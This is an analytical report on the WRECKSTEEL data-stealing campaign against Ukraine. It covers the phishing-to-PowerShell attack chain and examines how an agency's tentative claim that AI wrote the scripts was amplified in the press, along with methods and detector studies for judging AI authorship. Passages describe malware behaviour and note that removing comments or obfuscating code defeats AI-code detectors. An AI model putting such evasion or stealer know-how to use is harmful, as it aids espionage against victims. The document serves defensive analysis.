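# The WRECKSTEEL data-theft campaign against Ukraine and the evidence that AI wrote its scripts

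## The attacks and how the WRECKSTEEL stealer worked

WRECKSTEEL is a stealer for Windows, meaning malware that copies data from a computer and sends it to a server the attackers control. Many stealers look for passwords and cookies in a web browser, but WRECKSTEEL takes documents, images and screenshots. Ukraine's national computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, named the malware in spring 2025, when it warned that attackers had used it against state bodies and critical infrastructure. WRECKSTEEL is fairly simple, but it is worth examining because CERT-UA's parent agency said in October 2025 that there was reason to believe AI had generated some of its scripts.

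### CERT-UA and its numbers

CERT-UA, which investigates cyber incidents in Ukraine and publishes alerts about them, works under the State Service of Special Communications and Information Protection (SSSCIP), the agency responsible for government cybersecurity. *Russian Cyber Operations*, SSSCIP's overview of the first half of 2025, reports 3,018 incidents, 17% more than in the previous half-year. Of the attacks, 34% targeted local authorities, 23% the military and 19% government organisations. The WRECKSTEEL alert concerned at least three attacks in March 2025, so the campaign was a very small part of CERT-UA's caseload.

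CERT-UA numbers each alert, and the one about WRECKSTEEL is CERT-UA#14283. The alert also uses the label UAC-0219, which refers to a cluster of activity, meaning attacks similar enough for CERT-UA to track together. CERT-UA can track the same cluster across many alerts. In *UAC-0200* (2025), an alert about a different campaign that same March, it noted that it had been tracking the UAC-0200 cluster since at least the summer of 2024.

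A UAC number does not indicate which person, unit or country is behind a cluster, but SSSCIP has identified who is behind some of them. It identifies UAC-0002 as Sandworm, a unit of the Russian military intelligence service GRU, and treats UAC-0125 as a subcluster of UAC-0002, so one organisation can have several numbers. SSSCIP has not publicly identified who is behind UAC-0219.

CERT-UA published the alert in the first days of April 2025, but sources differ on the exact day. *UAC-0219*, an entry in Malpedia, a malware catalogue run by the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE, gives the date as 1 April. Antoniuk, in *Hackers hit Ukrainian state agencies, critical infrastructure with new ‘Wrecksteel’ malware*, reported that CERT-UA released it on a Thursday, which would be 3 April. CERT-UA may have posted the text first and publicised it two days later.

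### One attack, from the email to the upload

The attack began with an email from a real account that the attackers had already taken over. The recipient may know the address, and the email gets past the checks that mail systems use to catch forged senders. Other attackers sent Signal messages from the hijacked accounts of victims' existing contacts to increase trust, according to CERT-UA's UAC-0200 alert. It is not publicly known how the UAC-0219 attackers took over the email accounts.

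In one of the incidents, according to Antoniuk, the email claimed that a Ukrainian government agency planned to cut salaries and linked to a list of the employees affected. This is a good lure for civil servants because almost anyone would want to check the list for their own name right away, and such lists are normally sent as files. The Hacker News (2025) presents the salary story as the pretext of the whole campaign. Antoniuk's narrower wording is safer to rely on, since other emails may have used other stories.

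The link led to a public file-sharing service, either DropMeFiles or Google Drive. Sometimes the attackers put it in an attached PDF instead of the email itself. According to SSSCIP's overview, attackers use such services because organisations trust them and rarely block traffic to them, so a malicious download is hard to tell apart from ordinary ones. The companies that run the services usually remove the file within a few hours of a Ukrainian request, but that is often enough time for the attackers.

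The link downloaded a loader, a small program that only fetches another program and starts it. The attackers had written it in VBScript, an old scripting language for Windows. *UAC-0219 Attack Detection* (Zahorulko, 2025) adds that the loader's file name typically ended in .js. This is odd because .js is the ending for JavaScript, a different language, and Windows normally uses the ending to decide how to run a script. Zahorulko works for SOC Prime, a company that sells rules for detecting attacks. The techniques SOC Prime matched to this alert include both languages, so the loader may have existed in more than one form.

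The attack probably needed two actions from the victim, clicking the link and then opening what looked like the list, because a file-sharing site ordinarily provides a file that someone has to open. Several summaries imply that the click alone infected the computer. None of the public accounts of UAC-0219's attack mentions a flaw in Windows or any other software. By contrast, some other attackers in the same SSSCIP overview exploited flaws in the webmail programs Roundcube and Zimbra, so that opening an email was enough to run their code.

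Once running, the loader fetched a script in PowerShell, the newer and more capable scripting language that comes with Windows, and started it. This script was the stealer proper. It searched the computer for files whose names had certain endings. The fullest list in English is in Cybersecurity Help's *UAC-0219 targets Ukraine’s government agencies with WRECKSTEEL stealer*, and it has fifteen entries:

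- text documents, spreadsheets and PDFs: .doc, .docx, .txt, .rtf, .odt, .pdf, .xls, .xlsx, .csv, .ods
- presentations: .ppt, .pptx
- images: .png, .jpg, .jpeg

These are files an official produces and receives in ordinary work, including scans and photographs of paper documents. The .odt and .ods extensions belong to LibreOffice and similar free office programs, so the attackers did not assume that every victim used Microsoft's. The list omits mail archives, compressed folders and password databases. Searching by file extension is also crude, but the script could steal documents without analyzing them, and the attackers could pick out the valuable ones later.

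The script also took screenshots, which can capture information that isn't saved as a file on the computer, such as an open email or a page in an internal web system.

Finally, the stealer uploaded the files and screenshots to the attackers' server with curl.exe, a small data-transfer program included in current versions of Windows. Zahorulko's summary can be read as saying that curl took the screenshots, which it cannot do; SSSCIP is clear that curl did the uploading. Although the attackers used other people's services to deliver the malware, they received the stolen data on their own server, which defenders can block once they have found it.

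Only the email in this chain needed tailoring to the victim. The WRECKSTEEL scripts would have worked on nearly any office Windows computer. By contrast, Sandworm attacked the state railway company Ukrzaliznytsia on 23 March 2025, the same month as the recorded WRECKSTEEL attacks, with malware built around that company's own systems.

### The 2024 version and the 2025 version

CERT-UA first recorded the group's activity in the first half of 2025, then found signs that it went back to at least autumn 2024. The attackers had changed their tools in between.

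In the 2024 attacks, the victim received a single .exe file that the attackers had made with NSIS, a free tool for building software installers. The file contained a decoy PDF or JPG for the victim to look at and the stealer, which was then written in VBScript. It also contained IrfanView, a popular and legitimate image viewer that the attackers used to take screenshots.

The 2024 version of the stealer used the image viewer IrfanView to take screenshots because VBScript has no built-in way to capture the screen. PowerShell can use Windows graphics functions directly, so when the attackers rewrote the stealer in PowerShell, the script could take screenshots itself, and they stopped using IrfanView from 2025. Cybersecurity Help describes this as an enhancement of the malware's capabilities, which overstates it a little, since the 2024 version already stole files and took screenshots. The 2025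 version did the same with fewer parts and no longer left an unexpected image viewer on an office computer, where somebody might notice it.

The change in packaging may have mattered more. The 2024 file contained the stealer. In 2025 the victim's computer received only the loader, which downloaded the stealer when it ran. This lets an attacker change the stealer without sending new emails. It also means that an investigator who finds the loader after the download address has stopped working may be unable to obtain the stealer.

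In 2025, only the loader was still written in VBScript. This is easy to get wrong because accounts differ on what the name WRECKSTEEL covers. The Hacker News uses it for both the loader and the PowerShell script, while SSSCIP uses it for the stealer alone. The Ukrainian edition of SSSCIP's overview, *Російські кібероперації*, describes WRECKSTEEL as a script, written first in VBScript and later in PowerShell, that a separate VBS script downloads and launches. SSSCIP's usage is the better one to follow because its remark about AI covers only the PowerShell scripts, not the 2024 stealer or the loader.

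### Why a quick report mattered

The UAC-0219 scripts steal data and then stop, a tactic SSSCIP calls "Steal & Go". The agency wrote that they have no mechanism for persistence, which means continuing to run, or letting the attacker back in, after a restart. Most spying malware persists by adding itself to the list of programs that start with Windows or by setting up a scheduled task.

Because WRECKSTEEL does not persist on the machine, victims have no hidden program to remove, but investigators also lose the evidence they usually find. Persistent malware can turn up in a routine scan weeks later, still contacting its server. A WRECKSTEEL attack may leave little except an email, a downloaded file and some log entries, and people delete emails and computers overwrite logs. Paganini (2025), in *CERT-UA reports attacks in March 2025 targeting Ukrainian agencies with WRECKSTEEL Malware*, gives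 the lack of persistence as the reason to report any sign of an attack to CERT-UA immediately. The Ukrainian news agency UNN carried the same appeal to the public in *The State Service of Special Communications reported new cyberattacks on critical infrastructure*.

Reporting an attack to CERT-UA cannot bring the stolen files back, but it can protect the next recipient. CERT-UA can ask the file-sharing service to remove the loader, get the attackers' server blocked, and warn the owner of the hijacked email account, who may not know it is sending anything. SSSCIP says it takes a few hours to block a malicious server once it is found, and the Ukrainian edition says a few hours at most, but someone has to notice something first. An early report also gives analysts their best chance of getting a copy of the PowerShell script while the loader can still fetch it. Without copies, nobody could tell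 how the script was written.

In its overview, SSSCIP treats the number of infected systems it has detected as equal to the number of threats it has neutralised. That is reasonable for malware that stays on a computer and waits, but less so for a stealer that runs once and stops, because the documents may well be gone before anyone detects the infection, and cleaning the computer afterwards neutralises very little.

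### Who UAC-0219 is, and whom it spied on

In April 2025, CERT-UA did not say which country was behind the attacks. Antoniuk correctly pointed out that most phishing espionage against Ukrainian government institutions comes from Russia, but that only makes a Russian origin probable. The title of an SSSCIP overview that discussed UAC-0219, *Russian Cyber Operations*, is further evidence. Malpedia's entry on another cluster, *UAC-0227*, dates the agency's publication on these new groups to 8 October 2025.

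A title is weak evidence about any one group in the document. SSSCIP's overview gives attributions where the agency has them, tying UAC-0001 and UAC-0002 to the GRU and UAC-0010 to the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, but it gives none for UAC-0219. Elsewhere the agency writes of "Hackers from Russia (and beyond)", so it did not mean to suggest that every attacker it discussed was Russian. Given the targets and the war, UAC-0219 most likely works for Russia or in its interest, but this is an inference, and SSSCIP has published no evidence that would settle it.

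SSSCIP describes the group alongside a similar one, UAC-0218, which also sends links to files on a sharing service, run by the Ukrainian company UKR.NET. Like WRECKSTEEL, UAC-0218's stealer, HOMESTEEL, searches for files by extension and uploads them, exists in VBScript and PowerShell versions, and has no persistence. SSSCIP does not say that the same people run both groups. The method is so simple that two groups could easily have thought of it separately, or one could have got it from the other.

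The sources also differ on the targets. The alert describes attacks on state bodies and critical infrastructure. SSSCIP's October overview describes attacks aimed at spying on the Defense Forces, in a sentence that covers both UAC-0218 and UAC-0219. These descriptions can both be true, since ministries and railways hold many documents about the army in wartime. It may also be that mainly UAC-0218 was spying on the military, or that SSSCIP learned more between April and October.

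Malpedia gives a third version, in which UAC-0219 gathers intelligence from military innovation hubs, the armed forces, law enforcement and regional government. This is probably a mix-up, because these closely match the targets that SSSCIP lists for UAC-0226, a cluster that sends Excel files with malicious macros and uses an unrelated stealer called GIFTEDCROOK. The same short Malpedia profile also describes the group's tactics as "consistent with state-sponsored APT behavior", but adds no evidence for this. An APT, or advanced persistent threat, is a skilled and patient attacker, usually a government one.

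The size of the damage is unknown. Neither CERT-UA nor SSSCIP has published how many computers were infected, how many organisations lost data or how many files the attackers took. The figure of "at least three" attacks is hard to interpret, because one attack could mean one email or a mailing to hundreds of people. *Кіберзагрози* ("Cyber Threats"), CERT-UA's overview of the second half of 2025, still includes UAC-0219 among the 24 clusters in its chart of activity for the year, but gives no new description of the group or its malware.

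## What Ukraine's agency said about AI, and how the claim was repeated

SSSCIP's 23-page overview from October 2025 mentions AI in two places: a general statement in the summary and a single sentence about WRECKSTEEL. The general statement is more confident, and much of the later coverage conflated the two.

### Two statements of different strength

In the summary, SSSCIP wrote that the use of AI in cyberattacks had reached a new level. It said hackers were no longer using AI only for phishing messages, and that some malware samples it had analysed showed "clear signs of being generated with AI". SSSCIP did not say which samples, how many it had found or which groups had used them.

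Eight pages later, after describing how WRECKSTEEL steals files, SSSCIP wrote only that there was "reason to believe" that the attackers had used AI to generate the PowerShell scripts. This is a weaker claim than "clear signs", which an analyst can see in the code and is unlikely to mistake. It means that the analysts had some grounds, which could be strong or thin.

The Ukrainian edition also words the two claims with different strength, so the difference is not a translation error. It uses "явні ознаки" (clear signs) in the summary and "є підстави вважати" (there are grounds to believe) for the scripts. Its summary makes a slightly stronger claim than the English one because it refers to "a number of viruses", which ought to mean several programs, where the English has "some of the malware samples", which can be copies of one program.

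WRECKSTEEL may have been one of the unnamed samples. It is the only malware in the overview that SSSCIP connects with AI by name, and summaries often make stronger claims than the pages they summarise. But the agency may instead have had other samples in mind that it preferred not to name, and considered WRECKSTEEL a less certain case. Neither edition settles this, so the weaker wording is more appropriate for WRECKSTEEL.

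### What the sentence about WRECKSTEEL covers

SSSCIP claimed only that AI was used to produce the PowerShell scripts, not the older VBScript stealer or the loader. It did not say that AI wrote UAC-0219's emails, and its remark about phishing messages was about hackers in general. It also did not suggest that AI chose the targets, took over the email accounts or ran any part of the attacks, or that the scripts contacted a language model while running.

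Even for the scripts, the word "generate" does not show how the attackers used AI. They could have asked a model for the whole stealer in one request, written most of it themselves and asked for the screenshot function, or given the model their old VBScript and asked for a PowerShell version. SSSCIP also did not name a model, so it is unknown whether the attackers used a commercial chatbot or a model on their own computers.

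The biggest gap is the lack of evidence that AI wrote the scripts. SSSCIP printed no code from them, described no features that pointed to AI, mentioned no test and gave no confidence level. The same document gives more detail elsewhere. It says that UAC-0226 borrowed a reverse shell, a program that lets an attacker run commands on the victim's computer, from a public GitHub repository called PSSW100AVB, so anyone can compare the code. For the attacks on webmail programs, SSSCIP gave the catalogue number of each flaw and, for Zimbra, the exact HTML attributes in which the attackers hid their code. It also attributed most of those attacks to APT28, a group it associates with the GRU, "with varying levels of confidence", so it does grade some of its judgements.

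Other organisations have given reasons for similar claims. IBM researchers, for example, cited extensive comments and error handling, among other features, when they concluded that a language model had probably written a PowerShell script from a ransomware attack. Similar details about WRECKSTEEL would have given outsiders evidence to assess.

### No mention of AI in April

CERT-UA seems not to have mentioned AI in its April 2025 alert about the same malware. Zahorulko summarised the alert in some detail, describing the scripts and how they had changed since 2024, but did not suggest that the attackers had used AI. That article mentions AI only when it recommends Uncoder AI, a SOC Prime product, for finding traces of the attack. Antoniuk did not mention AI in April either, nor does the passage of the alert that Security Affairs (2025) quoted. At least one of these three would probably have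 reported the claim if it had been in the alert, given how prominently the press covered it in October.

The claim appeared about six months after the first public description of the malware, and SSSCIP did not explain the delay. Its analysts may have noticed the signs of AI later, perhaps after collecting more scripts. Or they may have noticed them in March and left them out of the April alert, because alerts are meant to help people block attacks, and a script is blocked the same way whether a person or a model wrote it. The alert's failure to mention AI is therefore only weak evidence against the claim.

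### How the wording shifted

In October the claim moved from the body of the overview into news headlines. The Record's *Russian hackers turn to AI as old tactics fail, Ukrainian CERT says* (2025) and The Hacker News' *From Phishing to Malware* (2025) came out in the week of publication. Paganini's *Ukraine sees surge in AI-Powered cyberattacks by Russia-linked Threat Actors* (2025) followed on 10 October. UNN's *CERT-UA records new cyberattack tactics and AI use against Ukraine* (2025) and dev.ua's *From phishing to malware* (2025) covered the story in Ukraine. Of the six news stories cited here, only Cybersecurity Help's *Russian cyber operations in Ukraine intensify and shift tactics in H1 2025* (2025) did not mention AI in its headline.

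Estonia's Information System Authority (RIA), the government agency responsible for the country's cybersecurity, then took up the claim. It included WRECKSTEEL in *War in Ukraine's cyberspace*, a page it last updated on 11 February 2026.

| Source | Wording about WRECKSTEEL | Compared with "reason to believe" |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Help | "It is possible that artificial intelligence may have been used" | Weaker |
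| The Record | "Researchers believe AI tools were used" | Slightly stronger |
| The Hacker News | "There is evidence to suggest" | Slightly stronger |
| Paganini | "likely leveraging AI to generate PowerShell scripts" | Stronger |
| UNN | "likely using artificial intelligence" | Stronger |
| dev.ua | "One of the most notable AI-based attacks" | Much stronger |
| RIA | "Traces of AI-generated code have been identified" | Much stronger |

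The Ukrainian analysts may have meant "likely", but that word implies a probability above one half, and SSSCIP did not give a probability. "Possible" is too weak, because it is possible that AI helped to write almost any script from 2025. Cybersecurity Help also applied the remark to "Steal & Go" operations in general, which would include those of UAC-0218. It was less cautious about the webmail attacks, reporting that some had a high-confidence link to APT28, whereas SSSCIP had mentioned only varying levels of confidence.

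The order of the sentences in news coverage probably misled more readers than the choice of hedge. The Record named WRECKSTEEL and, in the next paragraph, quoted the line about clear signs of AI. The Hacker News began with the clear signs and then presented WRECKSTEEL as a notable attack. Each sentence is roughly right, but readers would naturally conclude that SSSCIP had found clear signs of AI in WRECKSTEEL, which it never wrote. By February 2026, RIA was stating more or less that, using WRECKSTEEL as its example of malware containing traces of AI-generated code.

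The phrase in dev.ua's story seems to have a similar history. The story's headline begins just like The Hacker News's, so the Ukrainian site probably worked from that article and turned "One notable attack observed" into one of the most notable "AI-based attacks". This version is the most misleading because it sounds as if AI had carried out the attack, though dev.ua gave the "reason to believe" wording correctly in the next sentence.

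UNN also attributed to CERT-UA the claim that AI-generated scripts make attacks faster and more flexible. Neither edition of the overview contains this claim. SSSCIP apparently issued a separate announcement too, since Paganini quoted an agency text that refers to the overview by its title. UNN may have found the claim there, but it could equally be the journalist's own interpretation.

The "surge" of AI-powered attacks in Paganini's headline also has no basis. SSSCIP did not count attacks that involved AI. It sorted incidents by severity and by type, such as phishing or malware distribution, and none of the types it listed concerns AI. The 17% increase it reported covers incidents of every kind.

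RIA's version matters most because it can look like confirmation from a second government. RIA used the phrase "have been identified" without saying who did the identifying, cited no source and described no analysis of its own. It also wrote that WRECKSTEEL looked for sensitive files "on a network", while SSSCIP described a script that runs on one computer, so RIA was probably summarising other people's accounts. Its staff may have discussed the malware with Ukrainian colleagues, but the page doesn't mention it. None of the seven retellings offers evidence beyond SSSCIP's overview, so they give no further reason to believe the claim.

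### The case for trusting the agency

SSSCIP's judgement still deserves some weight. Its analysts had almost certainly read the scripts, since they could describe the predefined list of file types and the upload with curl.exe. They also have wide experience of attacks. SSSCIP's *Cyber Threats* reports that CERT-UA and a second SSSCIP monitoring centre handled about 5,900 incidents in 2025, and UNN's *In Ukraine, about 15 cyberattacks are recorded daily* (2025) reports that CERT-UA tracks more than 150 clusters of activity. Many incidents involve no new code, so these figures don't show how many scripts the analysts have read, but the team must have a good idea of what attackers' PowerShell normally looks like. *Cyber Threats* does not mention AI, so it neither repeats nor withdraws the claim.

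The analysts could also compare the WRECKSTEEL scripts with UAC-0219's own stealer from 2024 and with the PowerShell version of HOMESTEEL, UAC-0218's similar stealer. SSSCIP described both groups under one heading but made the remark about AI only for UAC-0219. This suggests that its analysts saw something particular in the WRECKSTEEL scripts, rather than calling every basic PowerShell stealer AI-generated.

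SSSCIP may have had a good reason not to publish the details. Governments often keep detection methods secret because attackers who learn which features gave them away could remove those features next time. SSSCIP marked the overview TLP:CLEAR, a standard label for material that anyone may share, so sensitive methods would not have belonged in it. Partner agencies may have received more detail under a stricter label.

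But SSSCIP did not say that it was holding anything back, and naming one or two features would have done little harm, since IBM and others have published lists of such features. The judgement may instead have rested on an analyst's impression that the code looked like a chatbot's work. An experienced analyst's impression is useful evidence, but weaker than a documented finding, and readers can't tell from the published sentence which of the two the judgement was based on.

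Judging from press coverage, the Ukrainian government does not seem to treat WRECKSTEEL as a standard example of AI-written malware either. In May 2026, Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council issued a report on Russia's use of AI in cyberattacks. The Record's *Ukraine says Russia is deploying AI-powered malware on the battlefield* gives two examples from the report: LAMEHUG, which queries a language model while it runs, and ScopeCreep, a backdoor that Russian operators refined with AI. The absence of WRECKSTEEL from the article is weak evidence, because a news story has room for only a few examples.

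### What outsiders can check

Anyone can compare the two editions of the overview with the later accounts. Organisations can also search their own systems for WRECKSTEEL using the detection rules that Zahorulko describes. The rules detect behaviour such as running PowerShell in a hidden window or giving a file a double extension to disguise its type. They would work equally well on a script written by a person, so a match does not show whether AI wrote the script.

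Checking the claim about AI requires the script itself, and there seems to be no public, independent analysis of a WRECKSTEEL sample. Malpedia, which would probably list such an analysis, has only CERT-UA's alert and SOC Prime's summary of it as references for UAC-0219. Its description of the group includes WRECKSTEEL, but the entry isn't linked to any malware family.

Independent researchers may still be able to check the claim. CERT-UA's alerts normally include hashes, which are short fingerprints that identify a file exactly. A researcher with access to a large malware collection could use them to look for the same script. SSSCIP could make this much easier by publishing one of the PowerShell scripts with the server addresses removed.

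## How analysts judge whether a script was written by AI

A WRECKSTEEL script is plain text, and nothing in the file records whether a person typed it or pasted it from a chatbot. Analysts therefore have to rely on indirect evidence, and some kinds are much stronger than others. The first four rows below run from weakest to strongest. A call to a model comes last because it shows that a script uses AI when it runs, which is a separate question from whether AI wrote it.

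| Evidence | What it can prove | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Style, such as a comment above every step | The script resembles AI output | People write this way too, copy public code or use formatting tools, and AI users can delete the comments |
| Leftovers, such as an unedited placeholder or a chatbot's remark to its user | Somebody pasted in text without checking it, often from a chatbot | Tutorials and templates contain placeholders too, and a careful attacker removes them |
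| The attacker's own prompts, accounts or files | This attacker used AI, and sometimes for what | Investigators rarely get access, and AI may have done some other job |
| The AI provider's logs | Which account asked for which code, and when | Only the provider has them, and there are none if the model ran on the attacker's computer |
| A call to a model inside the malware | The malware uses AI while it runs | It does not show who wrote the malware, and an AI-written script needs no such call |

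### A script with the placeholder still in it

The security company Huntress published a good example of leftovers on 8 July 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Vibe-Coded Malware Caught in Active Directory Attack*. On 3 June an intruder had logged on to an organisation's Windows server with stolen credentials and, within minutes, run a PowerShell script to map the network's users and computers. Huntress' *Analyzing AI-Augmented Network Enumeration* describes how the company rebuilt the full script from a Windows log that records PowerShell code as it runs. Such a log, if the victim's computer kept one, could also preserve a script like WRECKSTEEL after its download link stops working.

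The best clue was an example server name that the attacker had never replaced with a real one. It was written directly into the code as the last of five ways the script tried to find the domain controller, the server that manages accounts on a Windows network. Huntress also pointed to the number of methods, since a person would normally pick one or two. The script's title, "100% Working AD Information Gathering Script - FULLY FIXED", suggested to the analysts that the attacker had pasted error messages back into a chatbot until the code worked. The script also printed its progress in four colours and produced a web page summarising the stolen data, which is an odd feature for a data-theft script.

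Huntress calls the script "undeniably AI-generated". This is very probably right, because it is hard to think of a person who would leave the placeholder, promise that the script works and use the colours, all in one script. Each feature is weaker evidence on its own. Someone who copied a template from a forum would leave the same placeholder, people who post scripts on forums also like to promise that they work, and the Huntress writer admits to using colours in the same way.

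Huntress has also used weaker methods. Its *Reflecting on AI in 2025* includes a screenshot of its analysts asking an AI whether AI had written a script. A chatbot will answer confidently either way, and its answer is weak evidence without a known error rate.

### GREYVIBE and the link to ChatGPT and Gemini

GREYVIBE is a Russian-speaking group that has attacked Ukrainian military, government and civilian targets since at least August 2025. In *GREYVIBE*, a report for the security company WithSecure, Hassan Nejad (2026) found no definitive link to any known group. The case therefore shows how analysts reason, but it is not evidence about UAC-0219.

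Hassan Nejad assessed each tool separately, with confidence in AI authorship ranging from low to high. It is low for early versions of PhantomRelay, a PowerShell program for controlling a victim's computer, where the evidence includes English comments and the author's naming choices. That seems right, because many programmers who speak other languages comment in English. Confidence is moderate for DAYLIGHT, which disguises PowerShell code, and moderate to high for LegionRelay, a second remote-control program whose design flaws looked like a model's work. It is high for a March 2026 rewrite of PhantomRelay and for a script that spreads it through USB drives, in both cases because of the comments.

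Some of the comments offer evidence beyond their style. One, which Hassan Nejad thinks a model very likely wrote, records that the user had explicitly asked for a particular way of starting PowerShell without a visible window. It preserves part of the prompt. A programmer following someone else's instructions might write something similar, but people seldom leave notes in their own code about what they requested.

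Hassan Nejad reports "strong evidence" that GREYVIBE used ChatGPT, Gemini and the image generator Ideogram, and illustrates it with markers in images that helped lure victims to fake websites. The text does not explain which marker points to which product, and it cites no logs from OpenAI or Google. The evidence for specific products seems to come from these images. The evidence about the malware comes from comments, naming and design, which rarely identify a particular model. GREYVIBE may well have used ChatGPT or Gemini for its code too, but the published evidence does not establish this.

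As with WRECKSTEEL, others left out the grading when they retold the story. The OECD's *Russian-Linked GREYVIBE Hackers Use AI Tools in Cyberattacks on Ukraine* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, has an AI-written summary that presents the use of both products in the attacks as fact.

### Evidence from outside the script

Flaws in LegionRelay exposed part of the attackers' server, and over several months WithSecure collected thousands of commands that the operators had sent to victims. Some were short commands that a person had obviously typed, while others were long blocks of PowerShell that looked AI-written. Because the same operators sent both, analysts can use the typed commands as a baseline for judging the longer blocks.

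Occasionally investigators see the attacker's own computer. *How an Attacker’s Blunder Gave Us a Rare Look* (Levy, O'Donnell-Welch and Tigges, 2025) describes how an attacker's mistake let Huntress do this. According to passages quoted in mbgsec's *An Attacker’s Blunder Gave Us a Look Into Their Operations* (2025), the analysts had the attacker's browser history and watched AI become part of the attacker's routine over three months. A history like this can show that somebody used a chatbot on a certain day, but investigators would need the conversation or a saved draft to connect the chatbot with a particular script.

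Analysts cannot always tell whether AI was used, even when they have the attacker's own files. The security company Rapid7 examined an attacker's exposed server and found several README files, the notes that programmers write to explain a project. Rapid7 said only that the files' structure and phrasing suggested that a language model may have written them, which is again a judgement about style.

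The AI provider's logs would be the best evidence, because the provider could compare the code its model generated for an account with the code found on a victim's computer. The match would have to be close, because a request for a harmless screenshot function would not show that the model wrote the rest of the stealer.

### LAMEHUG and its calls to a model

Analysts did not have to infer that LAMEHUG uses AI, because the malware, a Python program, contacts a model named Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct through the website Hugging Face. According to MITRE, which runs a public catalogue of attack techniques, the model returns one-line Windows commands for collecting system information and documents, and LAMEHUG runs them and sends the results to the attackers. CERT-UA received reports on 10 July 2025 about emails from hijacked accounts that impersonated ministry officials (The Hacker News, 2025),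 and a week later it published *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector using the LAMEHUG software* (2025).

A program that calls an AI model while it runs has to contain instructions for reaching the model, so an analyst can confirm the AI use from the code without estimating a probability, just as one can confirm that WRECKSTEEL uploads files with curl. But the call shows only what LAMEHUG does when it runs, and a person could have written all of its Python.

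CERT-UA attributed LAMEHUG to APT28 with moderate confidence but gave no rationale, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya noted in *Russian "LameHug" malware uses GenAI to automate attacks* (2025). The agency evidently sometimes publishes a judgement without its reasons, so the lack of published reasons for WRECKSTEEL doesn't show that it had none.

### How often automatic detectors get it right

Researchers have built programs that distinguish AI-written code from human code. Unlike an analyst's impression, these programs come with measured rates for how often they catch AI-written files and how often they flag human-written files by mistake (the false-positive rate).

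Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Files*, trained two versions of a small code model, one on AI-written files and the other on human ones. For each token, which is a word or a piece of one, their detector computes

score = log P(token, AI version) − log P(token, human version)

and then averages the scores over the file. A high average means that the AI-trained version predicts the text better. They set the threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of human files, and tested it on 11,773 files that a model had written or changed.

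| What the model did | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Wrote a whole file from a specification | 79% |
| The same, using models absent from the training data | 80% |
| Rewrote a whole human file | 74% |
| Edited a human file in place | 31% |
| Completed a file that a person had begun | 12% |
| Filled gaps in a human file | 6% |

A variant that scores blocks of eight lines raised the two lowest figures to 26% and 11%. Given the spread of results, a detector like this would have a good chance of catching WRECKSTEEL if a model wrote the script in one go, but would probably miss it if the model wrote only the screenshot function.

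The detector also depends heavily on comments. It caught an average of 47% of AI-written code across the six tests, but only 21% when Xu and colleagues removed the comments and 6% when they kept only the code tokens. Anyone can delete comments, and attackers often run their scripts through a tool that disguises the code.

Layout mattered much less. The researchers scored each test by its chance of ranking a random AI file above a random human one, so 0.5 is guessing. A simple test that looked only at spaces and blank lines scored 0.60. The full detector scored 0.84, and 0.80 after they stripped out the formatting. Neat indentation is therefore poor evidence of AI, and a formatting tool would do little to hide an AI-written script from this detector.

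False alarms were rare. The versions of the detector flagged between 0.55% and 0.81% of 19,445 files from repositories created before 2022, when few programmers had AI help. The files included 382 shell scripts, the closest match to PowerShell in the test, and the detector flagged at most one of them. PowerShell itself is not among the languages listed, and ordinary public repositories do not represent malware well.

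Detectors do poorly on kinds of code they were not trained on. On a separate collection called DroidCollection, again at a 1% false-positive rate, the best detector Xu and colleagues tried caught 14.5% of AI-involved files. After training on examples from that collection, it caught 94%. *AICD Bench* (Orel, Azizov and colleagues, 2026) used two million samples from 77 models and reached a similar conclusion. It found performance "far below practical usability", especially on unfamiliar kinds of code, mixed files and code made to look human. It covered nine programming languages, but not PowerShell. *Droid* (2025), which introduced DroidCollection, found that two detectors that were good at catching disguised AI code often failed to recognise human code, so their success came partly from labelling too much code as AI-written.

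Short scripts are even harder to judge. Xu and colleagues' detector wrongly flagged 9.9% of eight-line blocks in the pre-2022 files as AI-written. They attribute the much lower rate for whole files to averaging over the file. The two rates use different thresholds, so they are only roughly comparable, but a short script gives the detector less to average. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) found the same tendency in ordinary prose, where the human texts that a detector wrongly flagged averaged 221 words and those it correctly cleared averaged 421.

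Detection systems can also make the opposite mistakes from those analysts expect. *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026) describes a detection contest entry that labeled a two-line human function as AI-written because it was terse and had no comments. The system also labeled a GPT-4 function full of explanatory comments as human because it read like a tutorial. Analysts at Huntress or WithSecure would probably have judged both functions the other way.

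None of these studies measured how well a detector identifies the author of a short malicious PowerShell script. *AI-Generated PowerShell Malware* (2026) is the closest in subject. It found that model-written scripts often differ in wording from the real malware they imitate but do the same harm. A script's behavior is therefore little help in identifying its author.

### A worked example with invented numbers

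Even a good sign of AI authorship can mislead analysts, as the calculation below shows. Its numbers are invented because nobody has published real ones for attackers' scripts.

Suppose that AI wrote 30 out of 100 PowerShell stealers. Suppose also that a certain sign, perhaps a tidy comment above every step, appears in 80% of the AI-written scripts and 10% of the human ones. Then 24 AI-written scripts have the sign, and so do 7 of the 70 human ones. An analyst who finds it in a script should conclude that AI wrote it with probability 24/31, or 77%. In general,

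P(AI, given the sign) = (s × a) / (s × a + (1 − s) × h)

where s is the share of scripts that AI wrote, a is how often the sign appears in those, and h is how often it appears in human ones.

Now suppose that people write tidy comments more often than the analyst thought, and the sign appears in 30% of human scripts. Then 21 human scripts have the sign, and the probability that AI wrote the script falls to 24/45, or 53%, even though neither the script nor the way AI writes has changed.

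The result also depends on the share of scripts that AI wrote. If AI wrote 60% of them and the human rate is 10% again, 48 AI-written scripts and 4 human ones have the sign, which gives 92%. So the same comments should make an analyst more confident that AI wrote a script in a period when most attackers use AI than in one when few do. WRECKSTEEL dates from March 2025, and an analyst who assumes attackers used AI as often then as they do now could easily be too confident.

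Several signs together strengthen the case for AI authorship, but usually less than one would hope. With the original numbers, a second sign of the same strength would raise the probability from 77% to 96% if the two were independent. But a careful programmer tends to write both tidy comments and thorough error handling, so finding the second adds little to the first. An unedited placeholder has less to do with neatness, which is partly why the Huntress case is stronger than one based on a longer list of stylistic features would be.

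### What SSSCIP could have found in the samples

From the scripts alone, SSSCIP could have had evidence of AI use from their style, from traces left over from AI generation, or from code that called an AI model. Such code is very unlikely, because SSSCIP mentioned none, and when CERT-UA did find malware that queried a model, it identified the exact model within a week.

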